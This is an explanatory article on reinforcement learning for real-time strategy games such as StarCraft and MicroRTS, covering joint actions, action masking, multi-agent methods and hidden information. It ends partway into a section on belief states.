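# Real-time strategy games as testbeds for reinforcement learning: hidden information, simultaneous unit control and levels of command

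## What is a real-time strategy game, and how does an agent learn to play one?

A real-time strategy (RTS) game is a video game in which players gather resources, build a base, raise an army and fight while the clock runs, without taking turns. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. Well-known series include Warcraft, Command & Conquer, Age of Empires and StarCraft, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998 and which has a large professional scene in South Korea. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took up the genre in the early 2000s because people played these games far better than programs did. Much of the later work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

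### One match, decision by decision

In a two-player match of StarCraft, a player commanding the Terrans, one of the game's three factions, starts with a central building and a few workers beside a field of minerals. The player first sends the workers to mine. With each load they bring back, the player must choose whether to spend it on another worker, which pays for itself slowly, or save it for something that can fight. In *TorchCraft*, Synnaeve, Nardelli and colleagues (2016) regard the division of income between economy, technology and troops as central to strategy throughout the match.

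The player can soon afford a barracks, the building that trains infantry. A worker stops mining to build it, which takes many ticks (a tick, or frame, is the smallest step of game time). The order of construction matters because buildings unlock one another in a branching "tech tree", so an early choice limits what the player can make several minutes later. Placement matters too, because buildings can block the entrance to a base but can also trap the player's own larger units if laid out carelessly.

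Next, the player sends one worker to find the enemy. The rest of the map is hidden by the fog of war, the rule that players see only what is within sight of their own units and buildings. The worker earns no income while scouting, but the player gains information and then has to act on it. If the scout finds several barracks and few workers, an attack is probably coming, and the player should spend money on defence instead of growth.

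When the armies meet, the player tries to fight at a bottleneck or on high ground, which units below cannot see. During the fight, the player decides second by second which enemy to shoot and which damaged unit to pull back, while still giving orders to the base. The match ends when one side has lost all its buildings, though players usually concede earlier.

### The same match in the terms of reinforcement learning

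The *agent* is the program that plays. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with, here the game engine and the opponent. The *state* is everything in the game at one tick, including the position and health of every unit on both sides, the stockpiles, and each half-finished building. The agent receives only an *observation*, the part of the state that the fog leaves visible. An *action* is the set of orders the agent issues at that moment. Its *policy*, usually a neural network, turns observations into actions, typically by assigning a probability to each possible order and sampling one. Early in the match, a policy might assign a 70% probability to keeping a worker at the minerals and 30% to sending it to scout.

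The *reward* is a number that the environment returns after each step. In the plainest scheme it is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other tick, which makes it a *sparse* reward. The *return* adds up the rewards from a given tick onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This gives the agent a reason to hurry. But 0.99 is too low for an RTS agent that decides at every frame. It corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, or roughly four seconds of StarCraft. At the start of a 25-minute match, the final win would count for about $10^{-157}$. An agent for these games therefore needs a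 factor at or very near 1, or fewer decisions per minute.

The *value function* gives the expected return from a situation if the agent keeps its current policy. If a win earns +1 and a loss −1, with no discount and no draws, a value of 0 means an even match and 0.6 means an 80% chance of winning.

*Policy gradient* methods use these quantities to improve the policy. The agent plays many games, and the method adjusts the network to make orders that turned out better than expected more likely. The *advantage* measures how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. In its simplest form, it is the return minus the value. Suppose the value is 0.2 when the scout sets out and the agent goes on to win. The advantage is 0.8, and the update makes scouting more likely in similar situations. If the agent had lost, the advantage would have been −1.2. One game is weak evidence because the win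 may have had nothing to do with the scout. Plaat (2020) explains in *Learning to Play* that the signal becomes less reliable with every step between an action and its reward, and that averaging out the noise takes a great many samples. *Actor-critic* methods reduce the noise by training a value function (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor).

A widely used method of this family, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also limits how far one update can go. It maximises

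$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big(\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the chosen order divided by its old probability. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the old policy sent the scout with probability 0.30, the formula gives no further credit for raising that probability above 0.36 in the same update.

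The agent also needs an opponent. In *self-play* it plays copies of itself, so the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. But the opponent is part of the environment, and as it changes, the same order in the same situation starts to lead to different results. Beating the latest opponent also doesn't prove that the agent is strong in general. Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* reports that the three best programs in a 2011 tournament beat each other in a circle: Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 games out of 30, UAlbertaBot beat Aiur in 29 out of 30, and Aiur beat Skynet in 19 out of 30. A learner that trains only against its current self could go round such a circle without getting better. *League training*, which DeepMind used for its StarCraft II agent AlphaStar, guards against this by keeping a population of past and specialised opponents to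 train against.

An agent may not need a league, at least in a simpler game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network from random initial settings with PPO and a sparse win-or-loss reward, playing only against its current self. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Generals.io has fog, territory and growing armies, but a player can move troops out of only one grid cell per half-second turn. The result is therefore good evidence about hidden information and delayed reward, but little evidence about commanding a whole army at once.

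### The match as a formal game

Straka and colleagues model Generals.io as a two-player zero-sum partially observable stochastic game, and StarCraft fits the same definition. The parts are:

- a set $S$ of states, with a distribution $\mu$ from which the engine draws the starting state;
- for each player $i$, a set $A_i$ of actions. In StarCraft, one element of $A_i$ is a *joint action*, the combination of orders to all of that player's units at one moment;
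- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$, the probability that state $s$ leads to $s'$ when the players choose $a_1$ and $a_2$;
- for each player, an observation function $O_i(o_i \mid s', a_1, a_2)$, which determines what that player gets to see;
- reward functions with $R_1 = -R_2$, so that one side's gain is the other side's loss.

At each step, both players simultaneously choose actions, each from a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the history of the player's own observations and actions. The engine then draws the next state and sends each player a reward and a new observation, which the player adds to the history. The policy uses the history instead of the state because the player can't see the full state, and earlier observations can contain information that the current one lacks. For example, an enemy barracks that a scout saw two minutes ago is no longer in the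 current observation, but it is probably still standing.

In such a game the quality of a policy depends on who sits opposite. A *best response* is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent. If each policy is a best response to the other, the pair forms a minimax solution, which satisfies

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} U_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} U_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

where $U_1$ is the first player's expected return. The distance from this ideal has a name, *exploitability*, and measuring it means finding the best response to a policy, which can be very hard. Researchers usually report win rates against people and other programs instead. A high win rate leaves open whether some opponent that nobody has tried would win easily.

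### What chess and Go do not prepare a program for

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2013) explains why this method does not carry over directly to real-time strategy (RTS) games. Players act simultaneously, so there is no finished move to reply to. Actions such as marching or building are also *durative*, meaning that they run over many ticks, and at any instant most units are partway through one. StarCraft runs at 24 frames per second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds before the state changes, whereas a chess player may have minutes. The fog hides much of the map, and in most RTS games some actions succeed only with a certain probability. The number of possible states is also many orders of magnitude larger than in Go.

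Each of these features also appears in other games, such as hidden cards in poker and dice in backgammon. Real-time strategy games are difficult because they combine these features, and search can handle only small parts of the resulting problem. Robertson and Watson (2014), in *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI*, describe a version of chess-style search that David Churchill, Abdallah Saffidine and Michael Buro adapted to actions of different lengths. With 5 milliseconds of computation per frame, it could handle battles of up to eight units a side.

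Most programs of that period therefore divided the game into levels. Ontañón and colleagues distinguish three, with an estimate of how long a player keeps up one behaviour at each:

| Level | What it concerns | Time scale in StarCraft | In frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | All of a player's forces: what to build, research and train | about 3 minutes | about 4,300 |
| Tactics | A group of units: where and when to fight | about 30 seconds | about 720 |
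| Reactive control | A single unit: move, shoot, flee | about 1 second | about 24 |

Choosing to rush, which means attacking as early as possible with a quickly built army, is strategy. Surrounding the defenders on arrival is tactics, and having one soldier shoot, step back and shoot again is reactive control. Higher-level decisions restrict the ones below, but what happens lower down can also change the decisions above. For example, a skirmish that reveals an unexpected enemy unit can overturn the plan for the next several minutes. Players call running the economy and production *macro*, and handling individual units in battle *micro*. The boundaries between levels are loose, and Robertson and Watson count the control of groups and of single units together as tactical.

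### From Buro's call to TorchCraft

The research programme began with a call that Michael Buro, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, published in 2003. It named six challenges:

- resource management, or how to balance spending on defence, attack and upgrades;
- decision making under uncertainty, which includes acting on a plausible guess before any scout has reported;
- spatial and temporal reasoning about terrain and about actions whose effects come late;
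- collaboration between allies, some of whom may be human;
- opponent modelling and learning, since people need only a couple of games to find a weakness;
- adversarial real-time planning against an enemy who is planning too.

In *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research* (2004), Buro and Furtak gave a fuller account that added pathfinding and illustrated the state of the art with a map from Warcraft II. Strips of trees sealed off each player's corner, and a gold mine lay in the centre. Human players soon realised that they had to cut through the trees at once and claim the mine. The computer player started chopping only after it had run out of gold, and it lost. Buro and Furtak partly blamed the industry, because studios gave AI only about 15% of processor time and memory and offered researchers no way to connect their own programs.

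Buro's group responded with Open Real-Time Strategy (ORTS), a free game engine. Its server held the full game state and sent each player only what that player could see, so no program could cheat by using hidden information. ORTS competitions ran annually from 2006 to 2009. Volunteers then used reverse engineering to build the Brood War Application Programming Interface (BWAPI), which let outside programs play StarCraft, and researchers switched to that game within a year.

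Ben Weber of the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran the first StarCraft competition in 2010, at the conference on Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Digital Entertainment (AIIDE). It had four tournaments, from small battles up to the full game. The third had no fog of war, so the winner, MimicBot, could see its opponent's base and copy its build order, taking an economic advantage where it could. Overmind, a program from Berkeley that harassed its enemies with flying units, won the full-game tournament. An expert human still beat the top programs, according to the organisers' report, EIS's *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010).

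Overmind did not return the next year because, according to Churchill, its makers said that rushes from any of the three factions defeated it easily. A program can therefore win a tournament and still be easy to exploit. The 2011 champion, Skynet, lost to Oriol Vinyals, a former professional who later led the AlphaStar project. Buro and Churchill (2012), in *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*, attribute the defeat to Skynet's failure to adapt when Vinyals changed strategy mid-game. Its openings were strong, but most of these programs consisted largely of scripted rules that could not respond to a new plan. The contest has continued, and AIIDE invites entries for 2026 in its *Call for StarCraft AI Competition*.

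Reinforcement learning played a small part in real-time strategy research in those years. Robertson and Watson found that it was used mostly for unit control and seldom for strategy, and they suspected this was because strategy involves a huge number of possibilities and the reward comes late. Even in unit control, the results were modest. A 2011 system by Amirhosein Shantia, Eric Begue and Marco Wiering learned to beat StarCraft's built-in AI, on average, in fights with three units a side, but not with six.

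By 2016 deep neural networks had learned to play most of the classic Atari video games from the screen image, and TorchCraft, a software library largely from Facebook, connected StarCraft to the tools behind that success. At each step the game sends the learning program its current state, as a list of units with their positions, health and weapons, and waits for commands. Synnaeve and colleagues acknowledged that deep reinforcement learning had worked mainly where the agent sees the whole state, chooses among a few actions and gets its reward soon. A full RTS match, by contrast, has many units to command at once, an enemy hidden in fog, investments whose benefits come thousands of steps later, and decisions at several levels that have to fit together.

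## How can one agent command many units at the same time?

In StarCraft, a program can give an order to every unit it owns at any frame. It therefore has to choose a joint action each time, which is a combination of orders for all its units, and every extra unit multiplies the number of possible combinations.

### Counting states and joint actions

Ontañón and colleagues estimate the number of states by counting only where the units stand. On a map of 128 by 128 squares each unit has 16,384 possible positions. With 400 units on the map, the count is

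$$16{,}384^{400} = 2^{14 \times 400} \approx 10^{1685}$$

Chess has an estimated $10^{50}$ possible states, and Go has about $10^{170}$. The StarCraft estimate would be larger if it included each unit's health, energy and current order.

The exponent depends heavily on the assumptions. The survey gives a range of 50 to 400 units at any moment, and with 50 units the same formula gives about $10^{211}$. The formula also counts every unit as distinct, so two identical soldiers who swap places produce a new state. If each player had 200 interchangeable soldiers, removing these duplicates would divide the total by $(200!)^2$, or about $10^{750}$, leaving about $10^{936}$ states. Soldiers in the game differ in health, so this correction is too large, but it shows how rough the estimate is.

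For the branching factor, the number of joint actions at one decision, the survey supposes that a player controls 50 to 200 units with $u$ possible actions each. This gives between $u^{50}$ and $u^{200}$ joint actions. Estimating $u$ takes four assumptions:

- at most 16 enemies are in range of any unit;
- a unit moves in one of 8 directions, not to any point on the map;
- a worker builds only where it stands;
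- the player is Terran.

Units then have between 1 action (a supply depot can only idle) and 43 (a Ghost, a Terran specialist), usually 20 to 30. Since many abilities need time to recharge, Ontañón and colleagues estimate about 10 per unit per frame. With 50 to 200 units, that gives $10^{50}$ to $10^{200}$ joint actions per frame, not counting orders to buildings. A 25-minute game at 24 frames per second lasts $25 \times 60 \times 24 = 36{,}000$ frames. By comparison, chess has about 35 moves per position, and a game lasts about 80 moves.

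There are too many joint actions to list one by one, but their number is a poor measure of difficulty. Suppose 200 soldiers stand in a fire and each can stay or step out. There are $2^{200}$ joint actions, about $10^{60}$, yet a program that learns the right order for one soldier has learned it for all of them. The problem is hard when the best order for one unit depends on the orders given to the others.

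The estimate also assumes that every unit is free to take an order at every frame, whereas most units are partway through something. Ontañón (2017), in *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games*, measured the branching factor in actual play. He used MicroRTS (also written μRTS), a very small research game with workers, bases, barracks and three kinds of soldier on a grid. A search program played 120 games against scripted bots on eight maps, four of which appear here:

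| Map | Median | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8, one base each | 14.5 | 1,466 | $2.65 \times 10^{5}$ |
| 8×8, four bases each | 342.5 | $9.52 \times 10^{5}$ | $3.74 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 12×12, one base each | 30.5 | $1.23 \times 10^{6}$ | $6.14 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 12×12, four bases each | 15,330 | $1.08 \times 10^{17}$ | $8.07 \times 10^{19}$ |

The averages are far above the medians because a few decisions have enormous numbers of joint actions. These decisions come when both sides have most of their units on the map. On the 12×12 maps, two thirds of the decisions had fewer than 1,000 joint actions and about 14% had more than a million. The figures in the last row are too low because Ontañón had to leave out positions whose joint actions could not be counted within two hours of computation.

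### What fifty scores can and cannot express

Take 10 units with 5 possible orders each. They have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions. A network with one output per joint action would need nearly ten million outputs, and training would never try most of them. A network that scores each unit's orders separately needs only 50. It treats the choices as independent once it has processed the state $s$:

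$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{10} \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$$

This is a *factored* policy. It works well for the soldiers in the fire, but less well when orders have to match. Suppose two soldiers face two enemies, A and B, and an enemy dies only if both soldiers shoot it. A kill earns a reward of 1.

| | Soldier 2 shoots A | Soldier 2 shoots B |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1 shoots A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Soldier 1 shoots B** | 0 | 1 |

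Adding a separate score for each soldier cannot produce this table. If it could, the two matching entries would have the same total as the two mismatched ones, since each total would include all four scores once. Instead, the matching entries total 2 and the mismatched ones total 0. The closest additive fit gives every entry 0.5, which does not help in choosing a target.

A factored policy can still play this situation perfectly by following a convention, such as always shooting A. It cannot randomly have both soldiers shoot A half the time and both shoot B the other half, because one soldier's choice would have to depend on the other's. A convention can also be hard to learn. If soldier 1 shoots A with probability $p$ and soldier 2 with probability $q$, the expected reward is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, and its slope with respect to $p$ is $2q - 1$. At $q = 0.5$ the slope is zero, so on average soldier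 1 gets no learning signal until chance moves $q$ away from 0.5.

The soldiers may also settle on the worse target. If killing A earns 1 and killing B earns only 0.8, the slope becomes $1.8q - 0.8$. Soldier 1 then learns to shoot A only if soldier 2 already shoots A more than 44% of the time. If both soldiers start out shooting A 30% of the time, they will settle on B.

### Searching through combinations

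In 2013, Ontañón proposed a search method that scores each unit's actions separately to find promising joint actions, but also records how whole combinations turned out. It builds on Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position and averages their results. Choosing what to simulate next is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, like a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. A standard bandit rule called UCB1 tries every option once before it repeats any. With ten million options and time for only a thousand simulations, it never tries any option twice, so its choice is effectively random.

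In a *combinatorial* bandit each unit is a variable, its possible orders are the values, and a joint action is one combination of values. Ontañón's *naive sampling* assumes that the reward is roughly a sum of one contribution per unit:

$$\mu(x_1, \dots, x_n) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu_i(x_i)$$

The program keeps a small table of average results for each unit's orders, and another table for the complete joint actions it has tried. Each round then runs as follows, with the settings that did best in Ontañón's comparison of sampling methods:

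1. With probability 0.8 the program explores, and otherwise it exploits.
2. To explore, it assembles a joint action unit by unit. For each unit it takes the order with the best average so far with probability 0.6, and a random order with probability 0.4. It adds the result to the table of complete joint actions.
3. To exploit, it picks the joint action with the best average from that table.
4. It simulates the game from there and uses the score to update the average for the joint action and for each order in it.

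At the end it plays the joint action that it has sampled most often.

With the two soldiers, the per-unit averages all stay near 0.5 and give no guidance. But the program also records an average for each whole combination it tries. It soon tries a matching pair by chance, records an average of 1 for it, and keeps choosing it. This fails when good combinations are rare and the per-unit averages don't help find them. If ten soldiers each had five targets and earned a reward only when all ten chose the same one, 5 of the 9,765,625 joint actions would succeed, and a thousand simulations would almost certainly miss them. Naive sampling relies on orders that are good on average tending to combine into good joint actions.

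Ontañón tested the method on three MicroRTS positions. In the smallest, with 10,368 legal joint actions, its lead over the best rival was within the margin of error. In the largest, with $9.28 \times 10^{22}$ legal joint actions, it was significantly ahead after 300 simulations. After 10,000 simulations, its chosen joint action scored about 0.179 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.174 for the nearest rival and 0.150 for UCB1.

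The method has to run new simulations for every decision. A thousand simulations took 0.27 seconds on the 8×8 maps and 0.62 seconds on the 12×12 maps, and Ontañón estimated that faster code could run 200 to 1,000 in the time a commercial game allows. The method also needs a simulator that can run ahead from the true current state, which the program always knew in his experiments because they had no fog of war.

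### Building one order from parts

A trained policy network moves most of this cost into training, because at play time it only has to turn an observation into orders. Its outputs still have to cover the choices. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, connected MicroRTS to reinforcement learning software and gave each order eight parts. On a 16 by 16 map they have these numbers of options:

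| Part of the order | Options |
|---|---|
| Which unit, given by its cell | 256 |
| Type: nothing, move, harvest, return, produce, attack | 6 |
| Direction to move | 4 |
| Direction to harvest | 4 |
| Direction to return resources | 4 |
| Direction in which to place a new unit or building | 4 |
| What to produce | 7 (6 in the formulas below) |
| Cell to attack, in a 7 by 7 square around the unit | 49 |

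For a map of height $h$ and width $w$ and an attack range $a_r$, their formula for the number of possible orders to a single unit is

$$hw \times 6 \times 4^4 \times 6 \times a_r^2 = 9216\,hw\,a_r^2$$

With $hw = 256$ and $a_r = 7$, this comes to $9216 \times 256 \times 49 = 115{,}605{,}504$, or about 116 million. Huang and colleagues report "about 50 million", which does not follow from their formula.

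Their remedy is *action composition*: the network scores the options for each part separately and samples one option from each. The log-probability of the order is then the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{d} \log \pi(a^d \mid s)$$

The number of outputs is now the sum of the options instead of their product. The formula $hw + 36 + a_r^2$ gives $256 + 36 + 49 = 341$, although the paper prints 301. The 36 is also doubtful, since the terms it replaces ($6+4+4+4+4+6$) add up to 28, which would make 333 outputs. With seven options for what to produce, as in the table, the total is 334. By any of these counts, there are a few hundred outputs instead of more than a hundred million.

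Most of the 116 million orders are duplicates, because the engine uses only the parts of an order that belong to the chosen type. For example, "move north" is the same order whatever the attack cell is. Counting only the parts the engine uses, a unit has 1 way to do nothing, 4 to move, 4 to harvest, 4 to return, 28 to produce and 49 to attack. That makes 90 orders per cell, or 23,040 on the whole map. Composition still saves many outputs, but the alternative is a list of 23,040 distinct orders rather than 116 million.

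Composition has the same weakness as the factored policy for ten units, since it picks the parts of an order without regard to one another. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, describe an alternative for the StarCraft II learning environment that DeepMind and Blizzard released. An *autoregressive* policy chooses the parts in sequence and conditions each on those already chosen:

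$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{l=0}^{L} \pi(a^l \mid a^{<l}, s)$$

Where to click depends on the command, so it makes sense to choose the command first and the location second. Vinyals and colleagues used a simpler method in their baseline agents, choosing each part of an order independently, while AlphaStar later chose the parts in sequence.

### Unit by unit, or every cell at once

An order with eight parts still commands only one unit. *Comparing Observation and Action Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning in μRTS* (Huang and Ontañón, 2019) compares two simple ways to control several units with one order per time step. One agent received the whole map and chose which unit to command. The other received one unit at a time, in rotation, along with the surrounding cells.

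On a 4 by 4 map with two workers, the agent that took units in rotation gathered 67 resources on average, while the agent that had to pick a unit gathered 13 and learned to use only one of its workers. On an 8 by 8 map, both learned almost nothing. The two agents also received different amounts of the map, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of having to pick a unit, which Huang and Ontañón think explains the gap.

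Gym-μRTS goes further and lets the agent command all its units within the same tick. One of its two methods, *Unit Action Simulation*, builds the joint action in sequence:

1. The policy picks one of the player's free units and an order for it.
2. The software computes a simulated game state in which the unit has received that order.
3. The policy takes this simulated state as its input and picks the next unit and order.
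4. When every free unit has an order, the software throws away the simulated states and sends all the orders to the real game together.

Later choices can thus take account of earlier ones, which is what the two soldiers need. In Gym-μRTS, though, the input records that a unit is attacking but not its target, so the second soldier's choice can depend on whether the first is shooting but not on which enemy it is shooting at.

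*Grid-Wise Control for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Game AI* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents the other method, GridNet, which treats the map as an image. A convolutional network, of the kind used to label each pixel of a photograph, outputs an order for every cell in a single pass. Each unit carries out the order for the cell it stands on, and orders for empty cells have no effect. On a 4 by 5 map with two workers and a base, the network issues 20 orders and the game executes 3.

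GridNet's number of outputs depends on the size of the map, not the number of units, so units can die or appear without any change to the network. This requires a larger output layer, with 19,968 scores for a 16 by 16 map at 78 scores per cell. GridNet is faster than Unit Action Simulation when the player has many units and slower when there are few. Huang and colleagues also note that Unit Action Simulation credits rewards to individual orders, while GridNet credits them to the joint action.

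Han and colleagues trained GridNet in StarCraft II battles with five Immortals (a heavy ranged unit) on each side, then tested the same network, without further training, in battles of 10 against 10 and 20 against 20. It won every test game against two scripted opponents. A method that let each unit choose its own actions but trained the units with a shared value function won 78% and 76% of its ten-unit games against the two opponents, and 55% and 49% of its twenty-unit games. Units that learned independently won at most 3%.

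This is good evidence that one network can handle a changing number of units, but weaker evidence about coordination. GridNet multiplies the cells' action probabilities together, so it is a factored policy, and its units coordinate only through the information that nearby cells share inside the network. Han and colleagues also limited each unit to moving in one of eight directions or attacking the nearest enemy. Two soldiers standing side by side usually have the same nearest enemy, so if both attack, they will usually choose the same target even if the network hasn't learned to coordinate them.

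*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) calls sequential choice a dominant approach to joint actions and tests it against a policy that generates the joint action without a fixed order. *SAINT* (2025) notes that the numbering of units is often arbitrary, so a policy that chooses in sequence imposes an order the problem lacks. Its network treats the individual choices as an unordered set and lets each influence the others before assigning probabilities. It outperformed both factored and sequential policies on problems with up to $1.35 \times 10^{18}$ joint actions.

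### Leaving out illegal orders

Most orders a network can output are illegal at any given moment. A player can't command an empty cell, harvest from bare ground or build a barracks without enough money. *Invalid action masking* sets the probability of such orders to zero before the policy samples an order.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) illustrates invalid action masking with four actions whose raw scores are all 1.0. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives each action 0.25. If the third action is illegal, the program replaces its score with a very large negative number, such as $-10^8$, and applies softmax again, which changes the probabilities to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33.

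The mask also changes what the network learns. Suppose the agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. The update pushes the four scores in these directions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (illegal) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With a mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The update leaves the illegal action's score unchanged, so the network doesn't have to learn a rule that the game engine already enforces. Huang and Ontañón also prove that this update is a proper policy gradient. In any state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities form a differentiable policy, and the update is the gradient of that policy.

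They compared masking with the common alternative, a negative reward for each illegal order. The task was to harvest resources on MicroRTS maps from 4 by 4 to 24 by 24 cells, with 500,000 training steps. The agent usually had two units it could command, so a random choice of cell was valid one time in 8 on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest. The mask covered the choice of unit and the choice of attack target.

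The masked agent reached a return of 40, which counted as solving the task, on every map. The penalised agents did so only on the 4 by 4 map with the mildest penalty, −0.01, and on larger maps their average return never exceeded 1 at any penalty setting. On the 10 by 10 map, the masked agent found its first reward after about 250 steps, while the penalised agents took roughly 8,000 to 17,000. Under the harshest penalty, agents on most maps learned to avoid illegal orders but did not learn to harvest.

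An agent trained with a mask still depends on it after training. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from trained agents, the average return fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest, where about 150 of the 200 orders in each game went to an invalid cell. They also tried a shortcut that samples orders from the masked probabilities but computes the update from the unmasked ones. Its return was as high or higher on most maps, but the policy changed much more sharply from one update to the next, which they expect to cause problems on harder tasks.

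Huang and colleagues found that in the full game of MicroRTS, masking only the type of order made little difference, while masking the parameters as well improved play considerably. Even a full mask treats each unit separately, so it may allow two workers to move into the same empty cell, although only one can go there. Choosing orders one unit at a time can avoid this clash, because the software can update the mask after each order, whereas GridNet picks both moves at once.

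### One learner per unit

Another approach makes each unit a separate agent, with its own observations and choices, instead of using a single commander. The simplest version, independent learning, does badly because each unit's environment keeps changing as the others learn. A shared reward also doesn't show whether a particular unit's action helped.

*Value decomposition* trains the units together but lets them act separately. As *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains, each agent $i$ learns a value $Q_i$ for its own actions $u_i$, given its own history $\tau_i$, and a mixing function combines these into a value $Q_{tot}$ for the joint action. If every agent picks the action with the highest $Q_i$, the resulting joint action must also have the highest $Q_{tot}$. This consistency rule lets the agents act without consulting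 one another.

A method called VDN meets this rule by adding up the individual values:

$$Q_{tot}(\tau, u) = \sum_i Q_i(\tau_i, u_i)$$

As the example of the two soldiers showed, a sum of individual values can't represent every table of joint values. QMIX is more flexible, allowing any mixing function that never falls when an individual value rises, but it can't represent the soldiers' table either. If soldier 1 values shooting A above shooting B, QMIX must rate A at least as high as B whatever soldier 2 does, yet in the true table A is worse when soldier 2 shoots B. Both methods can still learn a good convention, because the units only need the best joint action to have the highest estimated value, even if the other estimates are wrong.

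The mixing function could include a term for every group of units that might interact, but $n$ units form about $2^n$ groups. Xu and colleagues instead build the function from continued fractions (fractions nested inside fractions). These contain products of the units' values, but their complexity grows only in proportion to $n$. They report better results than earlier methods on several tasks, including StarCraft battles. This research mostly concerns teams that fight together. A full match also requires deciding how many soldiers to train, and that decision doesn't naturally belong to any agent in a fixed set where each controls one unit.

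### A mouse and a screen, or direct orders

The number of choices an agent faces also depends on what counts as one action, which differs between the two main research interfaces. PySC2, the Python interface to StarCraft II that Vinyals and colleagues describe, is modelled on how people play. The agent receives a coarse map of the whole world and a detailed view through a movable camera. It selects units by clicking or drawing a rectangle, then gives the selection a command. About 300 commands with 13 types of argument make roughly $10^8$ possible actions, depending on screen resolution. In Gym-μRTS, the agent gives each unit its own primitive order, without a camera or a selection step.

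Harvesting takes far fewer commands in PySC2 than in Gym-μRTS. In PySC2, the agent needs two actions, one to select an area with workers in it and one to send them to a mineral field. The game engine then finds the path, returns each load to the nearest base and sends the workers back for more until they receive another command. In Gym-μRTS, a worker whose mine lies five steps from its base needs 12 orders per load: one to harvest, five to walk back, one to hand over the load and five to return to the mine. The agent has to learn this whole cycle from its rewards.

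In PySC2, the agent doesn't have to handle pathfinding or routine labour, and it can move a whole group with one action. But it has to learn to move the camera and select units, as human players do. Camera movements made up 43% of all actions in the 800,000 recorded human games that Vinyals and colleagues collected. Because the agent plays in a similar way to people, it can learn by imitating those recordings, and matches against people are fairer. Gym-μRTS removes the camera and selection, but the agent has to choose the full joint action and give much longer chains of orders. StarCraft II also has a "raw" interface that falls between these two and lets a program command any visible unit by its identifier. Vinyals and colleagues consider it cheating in a comparison with people, because it shows everything in sight at once and allows more precise control than a mouse.

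The interface also determines which skills an agent can show. Suppose ten soldiers must scatter in ten different directions to escape an explosion. In Gym-μRTS, that is one joint action. In PySC2, the agent has to select and move each soldier in turn, which takes 20 actions. At about three actions per second, the rate Vinyals and colleagues used in their experiments, the last soldier would start moving after nearly seven seconds.

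## What does the fog of war hide, and how do agents cope?

The fog hides enemy units, buildings and research, all of which exist in the game state. A player could discover most of them by putting a unit in the right place. Even removing the fog would not reveal the opponent's plans, such as an intention to attack in two minutes, because they are not on the map.

A player's buildings give clues to their plan. In *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games*, Hostetler, Dereszynski and colleagues (2012) point out that resources are scarce early in a match, so players have to commit to one path through the tech tree. Each building narrows down what can come next.

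### From observations to beliefs

Two matches can look the same at a given moment and still call for different play. In both, the player may see only the home base and some empty ground, but an earlier scout found three enemy barracks in one match and a second enemy base with no soldiers in the other.

The player needs a *belief state*, which is a probability for every possible state $s$ given the player's history $h_t$:

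$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$$

Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) note in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* that the belief is a sufficient statistic for optimal control, so an agent with the exact belief could forget the history and play just as well. They use the term *aliasing* for when two histories that call for different beliefs leave an agent with the same memory.

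After the player issues orders $a_1$ and receives a new observation $o$, the belief changes as follows:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \sum_{s,\,a_2} O_1(o \mid s', a_1, a_2)\; T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\; P(a_2 \mid s)\; b_t(s)$$

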